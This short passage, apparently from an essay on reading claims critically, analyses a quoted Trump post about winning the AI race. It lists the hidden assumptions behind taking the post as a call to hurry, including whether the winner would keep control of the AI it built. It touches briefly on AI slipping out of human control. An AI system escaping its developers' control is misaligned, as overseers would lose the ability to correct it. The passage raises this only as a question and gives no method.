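The questions also work on short texts. When President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he made a conditional forecast about whichever country comes first. Most of his readers would take it as a call to hurry, but that requires them to assume that an American victory would be good, that America can win only by hurrying, and that the winner would still control what it had built.
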